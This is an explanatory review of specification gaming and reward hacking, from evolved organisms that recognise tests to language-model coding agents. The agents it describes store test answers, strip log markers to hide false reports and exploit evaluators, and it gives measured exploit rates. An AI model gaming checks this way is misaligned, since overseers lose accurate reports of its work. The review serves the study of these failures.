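Both fixes greatly reduced hiding, but neither made the translations much more accurate. On the street scenes, the noise raised accuracy in labelling objects from 22.6% to 24.0%, while a method trained on matched pairs reached 40.4%. With the shortcut blocked, the networks still lacked the information they needed to learn the right translation. Bashkirova and colleagues also found hidden signals when translating images of one actor into another, even though each image in that task has, in principle, exactly one counterpart, so no information needs to be hidden.

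### Foragers that did not look at their food

Agents can memorise a test that repeats, even when they have no signal to copy. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied why neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones. Their simulated foragers met a series of edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or punishment for eating them. The experimenters changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answer into the networks and each forager had to learn it.

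The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a forager only had to do the opposite of whatever had been right the last time. Randomising which objects were poisonous did not prevent this strategy, because the foragers were not using the objects' identities.

Lehman and colleagues report that presenting the objects in random order easily solved the problem, though they give no figures. The fix should work because when food and poison are equally likely at every step, the last item doesn't help predict the next, so the alternation rule is right only half the time.

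### Organisms that stopped reproducing during a test

Charles Ofria's case was harder to fix. He was studying how digital organisms evolve to tolerate harmful mutations. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves and run faster if they perform certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to hold constant how fast they reproduced, so that any change would reflect tolerance of mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

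Reproduction rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and they had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop reproducing, so the test recorded them as slow. Outside the test, they met other inputs and reproduced quickly.

Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test. Lehman and colleagues report that this improved the situation, but reproduction rates kept rising because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it passed, it could reproduce faster in the normal environment.

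Testing each mutant several times would probably have helped, but some would still have slipped through. An organism that speeds up half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts, but one that speeds up 5% of the time would pass all ten about 60% of the time, although it would gain less from speeding up so rarely.

Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent. During the run, he removed any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This measured the behaviour he wanted to control. Random inputs had stopped the organisms from recognising the earlier test, but a single brief test still measured only a sample of their behaviour.

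### A step counter that counted as a solution

Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether there was a nutrient beneath them and whether the trail turned left or right, but they could not sense where it ended. They scored points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. The researchers expected that the best organism would follow the trail to the end, take one step too many and incur a small penalty.

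In one run, an organism achieved a perfect score. It had evolved a way to count its steps and stopped after a fixed number, exactly at the end of the trail.

By the definition used for the foragers, the step counter looks like memorisation. It relies on the length of one particular trail, just as the foragers relied on the alternating order of their food, and it would presumably stop at the wrong place on a trail of another length. Yet Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution and describe it as unexpectedly elegant.

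The two cases differ in what the researchers wanted. Ellefsen's group wanted to study learning, but the alternation rule let the foragers succeed without learning anything about the objects. Grabowski's group wanted organisms that could follow the trail, and this one did. Building a counter also takes a form of memory, which is an achievement in a simple program. If they had wanted an organism that could follow any trail, the counter would have been a fault, and the natural fix would have been to vary the trail's length.

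### Replayed Atari games and unseen levels

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested memorisation more systematically, starting with Atari games. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for these experiments, a game always began in the same state and contained no outside randomness, so the same sequence of button presses always produced the same result. A program could do well by finding a good sequence and replaying it. Marc Bellemare and colleagues built such a program, called the Brute, and showed that it could compete with agents that learned from the screen.

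Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed a fix called sticky actions. At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. If a memorised sequence depends on 20 button changes at exact moments, the chance that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The Brute's scores fell sharply under this rule, while agents that responded to the screen lost much less.

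Random delays do not rule out every kind of memorisation, because an agent can learn to recover from small disturbances in a level it knows and still fail in a new one. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that common ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent or reveal such memorisation. A more direct test is to train an agent on some levels and score it on others.

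In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) tested for overfitting with CoinRun, a game with automatically generated levels in which the player has to reach a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on levels they had never seen. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even with 16,000. More training levels narrowed the gap, as did standard methods for preventing overfitting, such as randomly altering the images during training.

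The same research group later built Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, and found the same pattern in almost all of the games. In some, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. An agent that scores well on a few hundred levels may therefore have learned much more about those levels than about the game.

Memorising a sequence can still be a useful first step. Go-Explore, a later method for difficult Atari games, uses the games' predictability to return to promising positions and find high-scoring sequences. It then trains a network to reproduce those results despite random disturbances. The researchers tested the finished network with sticky actions.

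## How often do searches driven by language models exploit their scores?

In some recent evolutionary searches, a language model writes the changes to each candidate program, replacing random mutation. People who run these searches report that candidates often exploit the score, but they give no overall rate. For individual coding agents, researchers have measured rates from 0% to about 85%, depending on the model, the task and the examples the agent sees.

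### Language models as the source of variation

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is one of the best documented examples. A user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. In each round, AlphaEvolve gives some of the better-scoring programs so far to a language model, which writes modified versions. The evaluator then runs and scores them. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator. A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

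In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of spheres. Each program had a fixed time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and was scored on the best object it found. A single slow, compute-heavy call to a language model could therefore start a lightweight search through millions of objects.

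Random mutations are made without regard to the goal, so only selection directs the search toward it. A language model also receives the problem description and the user's advice, and this information can matter a lot. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points that satisfy certain geometric conditions, it did not match the best known size without hints. After they told it only that this size was possible, it immediately did much better and eventually reached that size.

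A language model that knows how test software works can write a program that directly targets a loophole in the score, while random mutation can find one only by chance. But language models are also better at finding legitimate solutions, so they don't necessarily exploit scores more often than random mutation does.

### What AlphaEvolve's users report

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The paper describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". Another said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Before committing to a run of several days, participants often ran a short experiment, looked at what had evolved, corrected the set-up and started again.

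AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that checks each set-up for known kinds of exploit before the search begins. It caught common problems, but exploits still often appeared during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report what share of problems it caught, and they acknowledge having limited evidence that such tools are effective.

Some scores also rose by chance. One participant could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Participants often let a search continue to see whether an apparent advance led to further progress.

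Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar "cheating phenomenon". One cause was evaluators that checked a condition only approximately. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, a candidate can pass with a function that is negative between those points. Some searches also tended toward trivial solutions until the mathematicians designed an evaluator that excluded them.

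Both accounts come from people closely involved with AlphaEvolve, who have little reason to exaggerate its faults. But "frequent" could mean either that most experiments produced an exploit at some point or that a few difficult problems produced many.

AlphaEvolve also made real progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Exploits do less lasting damage in this kind of work because mathematicians can check the final object separately from the score. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues used other AI systems to prove that a construction worked and to check the proof by computer.

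### Two cases from self-improving and code-writing systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that modify their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. The software added a marker to the log whenever an agent used a tool, and the evaluator looked for faked markers in the agent's own text. One agent scored highly by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This prevented the evaluator from detecting false reports but did not solve the underlying problem.

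The experimenters found that agents used this kind of exploit more often when they could see the scoring functions. This supports the idea that language models use information about the score to find its weaknesses. Hiding the functions did not make exploits impossible, since an agent may still be able to infer what the evaluator checks.

The AI CUDA Engineer, from the company Sakana AI, evolved faster programs for graphics processors. Soon after announcing large speedups in February 2025, the company acknowledged that some programs had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the check for correct results. It then strengthened the evaluator.

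### Bits per byte as a target for agents

Agents can also search for better ways to train language models. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The score is the trained model's code length on validation text, in bits per byte, so improving it means improving both prediction and compression.

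*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent can edit the training file but not the evaluation file, and that the loop keeps only changes that improve the score. It reports that people who ran larger versions considered over-optimising the validation score the main weakness.

Even when the evaluation file is frozen, the loop can keep changes that scored well by chance. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect, and the score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte. The best of the 100 runs will typically score about 0.005 bits per byte better than the average, and the loop will keep that change as an improvement.

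The largest public record of this kind of search comes from Parameter Golf, the contest described earlier in which some entrants stored validation text inside their submissions. People and agents worked on it together, and OpenAI reports that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents.

The overall improvement was real. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) report in *Parameter Golf* that the best verified score fell 13.6% in 43 days, from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte. OpenAI reproduced every result on the official leaderboard. Part of the gain came from storing the model's parameters in six bits each instead of eight, which left room for a larger model.

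Another part came from a change in scoring. The original program divided the validation text into separate blocks, so the model often had little preceding text to work with. Giving it at least 960 preceding tokens for each prediction lowered the score by 0.032 but took 16 times as much computation. This really does shorten the code, since a decompressor could use the same preceding text, but the model itself was unchanged.

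Many of the lower scores were not real.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar suspected that validation text had leaked into the 48 entries that scored below 0.9, so they set those entries aside. Those 48 were about 3% of the 1,478 entries with a score, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often leaks occurred. The cutoff would have missed the two entries that stored validation text, since both scored above 1.

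The rules let a model learn from each passage of the validation text after it had been scored on that passage, much as Hutter Prize programs do. The organisers rejected entries that scored a passage again after learning from it, because the model had already been trained on the text it was predicting.

A code length is meaningful only if the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Suppose a program gives heads and tails each a probability of 0.9. It appears to record each fair coin flip in 0.15 bits, but no decoder could recover the flips from so little data.

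An entry by Idan3011 (2026) contained a similar error. It combined a neural network with an n-gram method, which predicts the next piece of text from counts of what followed the same few pieces earlier. The reported score was 0.3922 bits per byte. When another participant corrected the probabilities and reran the entry, the score rose to 1.5134. The entry's standard score, apparently without the n-gram method, was 1.1478, so adding the method had made the predictions worse. The entrant closed the submission the same day.

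**Miscounted text.** The score is bits divided by bytes, so counting too many bytes also lowers it. A 10% overcount would turn a true score of 1.20 into 1.09. According to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, entrants had to prove their calculation was correct, and an unfair gain from miscounting led to disqualification.

A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, according to the contest's documentation on Mintlify. This margin made it harder to win by luck, but entrants could still mistake small random differences for progress while developing an entry.

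Entrants could also credit the wrong technique. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries with and without each of dozens of techniques. Many techniques seemed to help a great deal, mainly because the later, stronger entries all used them. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, almost every technique's apparent benefit fell to around zero or slightly below.

They found one large exception, a form of n-gram prediction that seemed to lower scores by 0.080 even among strong entries. This estimate is probably too high. Only 61 of the 1,478 scores came from the verified leaderboard, and the organisers disallowed a common n-gram method because its probabilities were invalid and it leaked the answers. The best verified score also fell by less than 0.01 in the last eight days of the contest, when Paudel and Sheshappanavar say n-gram methods became prominent, and a real gain of 0.080 should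 have lowered it much further.

A similar problem arose in PostTrainBench, a contest that tests how well agents can improve a language model after its initial training. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the contest's organisers had to re-audit the leaderboard after agents built training data around the test questions. Some agents had also submitted a model already tuned to follow instructions instead of training the one they were given.

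### Gaps between visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far a visible score can overstate an agent's real success. They gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a program that reads a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. The written instructions covered everything that both sets of tests checked. The measure is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed.

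The researchers compared three search strategies. Linear always refines the latest version of the program. Autoresearch, based on Karpathy's loop, also refines one version at a time but keeps the best-scoring one. AIDE can branch from the most promising version and explore several alternatives.

No strategy was consistently safest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. OpenAI's Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

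Larger projects had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, although nearly all of them did well on the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed when combined with others. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A gap of 45 points therefore doesn't mean that an agent exploited the tests 45% of the time.

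Zhao and colleagues count such cases as reward hacking, but an agent with limited skill could produce the same result, because making features work together is harder than building them separately. They tested this explanation by adding combined-feature tests to the visible set. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine features once doing so raised its score. But on a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, the gap grew by 25 points.

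The compiler project also produced the clearest exploit. One candidate stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the candidate with the stored answers because its visible score was higher. A single exploit can therefore determine the outcome of a search, even when exploits are rare.

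### Exploit rates before and after harder training

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counted exploits directly. Thirteen models carried out tasks such as analysing logs or speeding up a program, each with an honest solution and possible shortcuts. A program searched the record of each run for signs of an exploit, such as reading answers from a file or altering the evaluator. Thaman repeated the tests with harder tasks that offered the same shortcuts. The table gives results for six of the models.

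| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Zhao and colleagues cite this study as finding that reinforcement learning raises exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. Those figures come from two different models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning alone. The difference could come from reinforcement learning, the lack of worked examples, or both.

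Thaman acknowledges this and points to similar differences at other companies. OpenAI's reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, all had higher rates than GPT-4o. This makes it more likely that reinforcement learning contributes to the problem. But Thaman says the Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and they had the lowest rates, so its effect seems to depend on what is rewarded and what else the training includes.

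The exact percentages may be unreliable. Thaman ran ten instances of each type of six-step task, plus 35 longer chains of tasks per model. Even one exploit in a task type should therefore give a rate above 1%, but the paper reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on all four types. The difference between 0.6% and 13.9% is large enough to remain even if the figures are well off, but smaller differences might not.

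The rates also depend on the test environment. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate across all 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no drop in task success. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

The rates are also uncertain because detectors can miss exploits. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the program had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but the program's rules could miss new kinds. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested language models as monitors on complete records of automated research, and all of them missed many exploits. Rates that rely on such monitors are probably too low.

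### Exploits that spread between agents

An evolutionary search repeatedly shows the language model high-scoring programs to build on. If one of them contains an exploit, the model may copy it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents pick up exploits in this way. They first trained two small models, one based on Qwen and one on Gemma, to write programs for an evaluator with known weaknesses. Both learned to exploit it. Hu and colleagues then gave 14 other models examples of programs that had passed the evaluator and asked them to solve new problems. A submission counted as an exploit only if it contained a known method of cheating, passed the weak evaluator and failed a stricter one.

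| Receiving model | Exploits after ten examples from the Qwen model | Exploits after ten examples from the Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |

Most of the other open-weight models had rates close to zero. General ability does not explain these differences, since GPT-5.5 is a strong model and almost never copied the exploit. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may be unable to recognise or reproduce an exploit, while some stronger ones decline to use it. The Qwen model's exploit probably spread more easily because it looked like ordinary testing code.

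These rates come from conditions that favour copying. The evaluator had known weaknesses, the problems were hard, and the two source models had been trained on documents about the testing software before their reinforcement learning. When Hu and colleagues left out either the document training or the reinforcement learning, almost no exploits spread.

In another experiment, agents in a chain passed programs from one to the next. Only the first agent received examples from a model trained to exploit the evaluator. On the full set of problems, genuine solutions gradually replaced the exploits. On hard problems, where genuine solutions were scarce, exploits often persisted, and in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents they became more common. Code comments justifying the exploits also became more frequent and persuasive. Having the coding agent or a separate agent review the code reduced the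 number of exploits, but separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too.

Hu and colleagues did not test an evolutionary search, but OpenAI saw similar copying in Parameter Golf. When an invalid entry scored unusually well, other entrants' agents sometimes adopted the idea and developed it further. Hundreds of entries arrived on some days, too many for the organisers to inspect by hand, so they built an AI system to flag entries for human review.

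## Why does search find trivial solutions so often?

Trivial solutions turn up in systems as different as evolved circuits and language-model agents, so their causes are probably general. Shortcuts may be more common than real solutions among the candidates a search produces. Random variation may favour simple behaviour. Selecting for an imperfect score also favours candidates that the score overrates. When the score depends on prediction or compression, the agent often helps produce the data used to calculate it. All four explanations could be true at once, but each fits some of the recorded cases better than others.

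### Shortcuts can be more common than solutions

Selection can only favour candidates that the search generates. Suppose a search tests 100 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, a million in all. If a random candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a shortcut, the search will generate about 100 candidates that contain one. If the chance of a real solution is 1 in 10 million, the search will generate 0.1 real solutions on average, so about nine in ten such searches will never produce one.

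This calculation treats every candidate as an independent random draw. In evolution, however, candidates inherit most of their genome from parents that scored well. Suppose a real solution takes seven changes, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of getting all seven at once is 1 in 10 million. But if each change raises the score and selection keeps it, the search needs only about ten tries per change, or 70 in all. Rarity therefore matters most when partial solutions score nothing, as with Layzell's oscillators, since almost no random wiring oscillates. Inheritance can also help shortcuts persist, because once a shortcut scores well, its descendants take over the population and most later candidates are variations on it.

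Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots show how many more genetic settings can produce one strategy than another. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and evolution set the strength of the connections between them. In a well-known design from Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which turns the robot towards the light. Watson and Ficici wanted to see whether evolution would rediscover this design, but some robots backed into the light and others reached it by spinning in lopsided circles. Lehman and colleagues report that the settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the genetic space, while the textbook design fills a tiny part because it requires the robot to balance slight turns in both directions.

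Spinning was a legitimate solution, though. It kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often. The case supports the claim that search finds common strategies, but it doesn't show that those strategies are bad. Spinning's robustness probably also helped it under selection, so how common it is may not fully explain why search found it.

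How common a shortcut is among the candidates depends partly on how the designer encodes them. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output code covered a very wide range of coordinates. It evolved to make an extremely distant move straight away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. If the encoding had been limited to nearby squares, no genome could have produced that move.

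Biologists can measure such differences in RNA, a molecule whose sequence of bases determines how it folds. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that, among all sequences of 20 bases, the most common folded structure is about 10 billion times as common as the rarest. For 100 bases, the estimated ratio is more than 10⁵⁰.

*The Arrival of the Frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) shows that how quickly an evolving population discovers a form depends mainly on how many genomes produce it. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, which reviews this work, reports that a common form can take over a population even when a rarer, fitter one is within reach. A shortcut could therefore take over because the search finds it first, even if a real solution would score higher.

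Scarcity does not explain every case. Zhao and colleagues report that the search in SpecBench's compiler project selected the program of stored answers even though it had already found a genuine compiler.

### Random variation favours simple outputs

Some outputs may be common because they are simple. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with 50 keys, a monkey has a 1 in 50¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character command can print "01" 500 times, so the chance of producing that string is at least 1 in 50²¹. A genome is also a set of instructions, so forms that need fewer instructions should arise more often.

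Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turn this into a limit on the probability P that a random input produces a particular output x:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

K(x) is the output's Kolmogorov complexity, approximated with a compression method, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most about one in a thousand. At 30 bits, the limit is about one in a billion.

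The limit comes from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the rules of the system can list all its outputs with their probabilities, then give the most likely outputs the shortest codes. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a code of about 11 bits. An output with no short description therefore cannot be common.

Johnston and colleagues tested whether this bias persists under selection. They evolved shapes made of square tiles and gave every shape with exactly 16 tiles the same maximum fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, but the 17 most symmetric ones made up about 30% of the shapes that took over populations, roughly 230,000 times their share of all 16-tile shapes.

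Researchers have since found the same bias elsewhere. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes it in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a simplified model of how bodies develop. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists other examples, including finite-state machines, dynamical systems and deep neural networks. Johnston and colleagues also cite evidence that the most common outputs of neural networks with random parameters are about as common after training, so the bias may affect trained agents as well as evolved ones.

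Simplicity bias could help explain collapse, because a constant output is about as simple as an output can be and many different faults in a program or network can produce one. It could also explain why an agent watches static, because standing still in front of a television is simple behaviour even though the data it produces are complex. But none of these studies measured whether gamed solutions are simpler than intended ones.

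The formula sets only a maximum for an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs with probabilities far below the maximum come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so the combined probability of these outputs must be small.

Complex outputs can also be more likely as a group than simple ones. There are about a million times as many strings of 30 bits as strings of 10 bits, which could make up for each one being a million times less likely. This matters when many complex answers score well. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the score. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which an expert dismissed as impossible to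 take seriously. These look more complicated than real rock layers, so the number of such layouts explains why evolution found them better than simplicity does.

Finally, the formula applies only if the system has many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, is nonlinear, does not produce mostly random-looking patterns, and is itself simple to describe. Dingle and colleagues illustrate the last condition with a system that multiplies each input by a 32 × 32 grid of random plus and minus ones, then records the signs of the results. More than half the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the details of the grid determined which outputs were common. Simplicity bias appeared when they built the grid from one simple row, shifted by one place each time.

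A complicated robot body or simulator might break the rule in the same way. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* states that researchers have not yet determined which systems show the bias, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that it may be weak for traits that many genes affect. Language models also do not type at random, so the formula gives little information about which programs they will write.

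### Selecting for a score also selects for its errors

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower version of this point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a score can break its relationship with the goal.

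| Form | Why the score and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score reflects luck as well as quality | A change to training code that had one lucky run |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | A lens system with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| Causal | An action raises the score without affecting the goal | A program that deletes the files of correct answers |
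| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the score | Digital organisms that stop reproducing during a test |

An evolutionary search by Gagné and colleagues produced the lens system, which met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. Nobody had thought to limit the thickness, because no ordinary design came close to 20 metres. Ofria's organisms fit the adversarial form only loosely, because they had no intentions. Selection favoured fast reproduction, while Ofria wanted reproduction rates to stay level.

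*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a language-model example of the causal form. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a learned score may come to reward length. Selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a score actively, but the coding agent that removed markers from the Darwin Gödel Machine's log suggests that newer models are.

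The regressional form is unavoidable but often mild. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, a candidate's true quality is then half its score. The top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 3.5 and has a true quality of about 1.8. Among a million candidates, the top scorer gets about 6.9 and has a true quality of about 3.4. The top score exaggerates quality, but a longer search still finds better candidates.

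A rare loophole can make a score that is useful for a short search useless for a long one. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 scores 20 points through a loophole and has a true quality of 0. A search of 100 candidates has only a 1% chance of finding one, so its winner still has an average quality of about 1.8. A search of a million will almost certainly find one and select it, so the winner's quality falls to 0.

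El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for errors in general. Bell-shaped errors cause only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme quality, the highest scores become negatively correlated with the goal. A designer who tests a few hundred candidates may see none of these extreme errors, which makes the problem hard to foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a designer can correct for regressional errors statistically, but extremal ones are harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

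These calculations assume that the error is unrelated to quality, which is often false. For example, a robot that cannot walk may gain more by falling over than one that can walk. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) develops a version of the theory without this assumption.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies are completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward. An unhackable proxy can still score two policies equally when their true rewards differ.

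In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one unrewarded room, the kitchen, is never worth more to the owner than a rewarded room.

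This holds only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, so it averages 0.6 points on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

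Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers any set of policies with volume, meaning that the set includes a policy along with every slight adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If one reward's weights are not a rescaled version of the other's, some small adjustment to the policy will raise one total and lower the other. The result still holds for the set of policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, because that set also has volume.

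A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies. At that point the two policies tie, and a tie does not count as hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding a special case in which the policies differ along only one dimension.

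The same 2026 paper extends the theory from rewards to predictive models. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On any set of policies with volume, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all equally. There is no general guarantee for finite sets. A model can therefore predict well and still lead an agent to choose the wrong policy, which weakens the case for using prediction as a proxy for competence.

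Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without large ones. Let δ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any outcome one step ahead, and let ε be the largest reversal the designer will accept. If each step pays between 0 and 1 point, the safe horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Small prediction errors add up quickly over a long plan, so making the model 100 times more accurate extends the safe horizon to only 101 steps.

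### Agents that help to produce their own data

The explanations so far apply to almost any score. Prediction and compression have a further weakness, which follows from the definition of code length:

average code length = entropy of the data + bits wasted by the model's errors

A system that learns from fixed data can reduce only the waste, but an agent that influences its data can also reduce the entropy. Perfect learning still leaves 0.47 bits per step on the earlier stream that switches value one time in ten, while an agent that moves to a constant stream can reach 0.

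For an agent that seeks surprise, the same formula favours noise, because only the entropy remains once the model has learned all it can.

If control over the data causes these failures, removing it should reduce them, and much of the evidence fits this prediction. Surprise minimisation worked in Tetris, where the player cannot keep the board still, but failed in a quiet maze. A model that predicts its own features can make them constant, which is impossible when the targets are fixed. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is the extreme case because it gives the agent complete control over what it observes. Copying and memorisation need another explanation because both occur even when the data are fixed.

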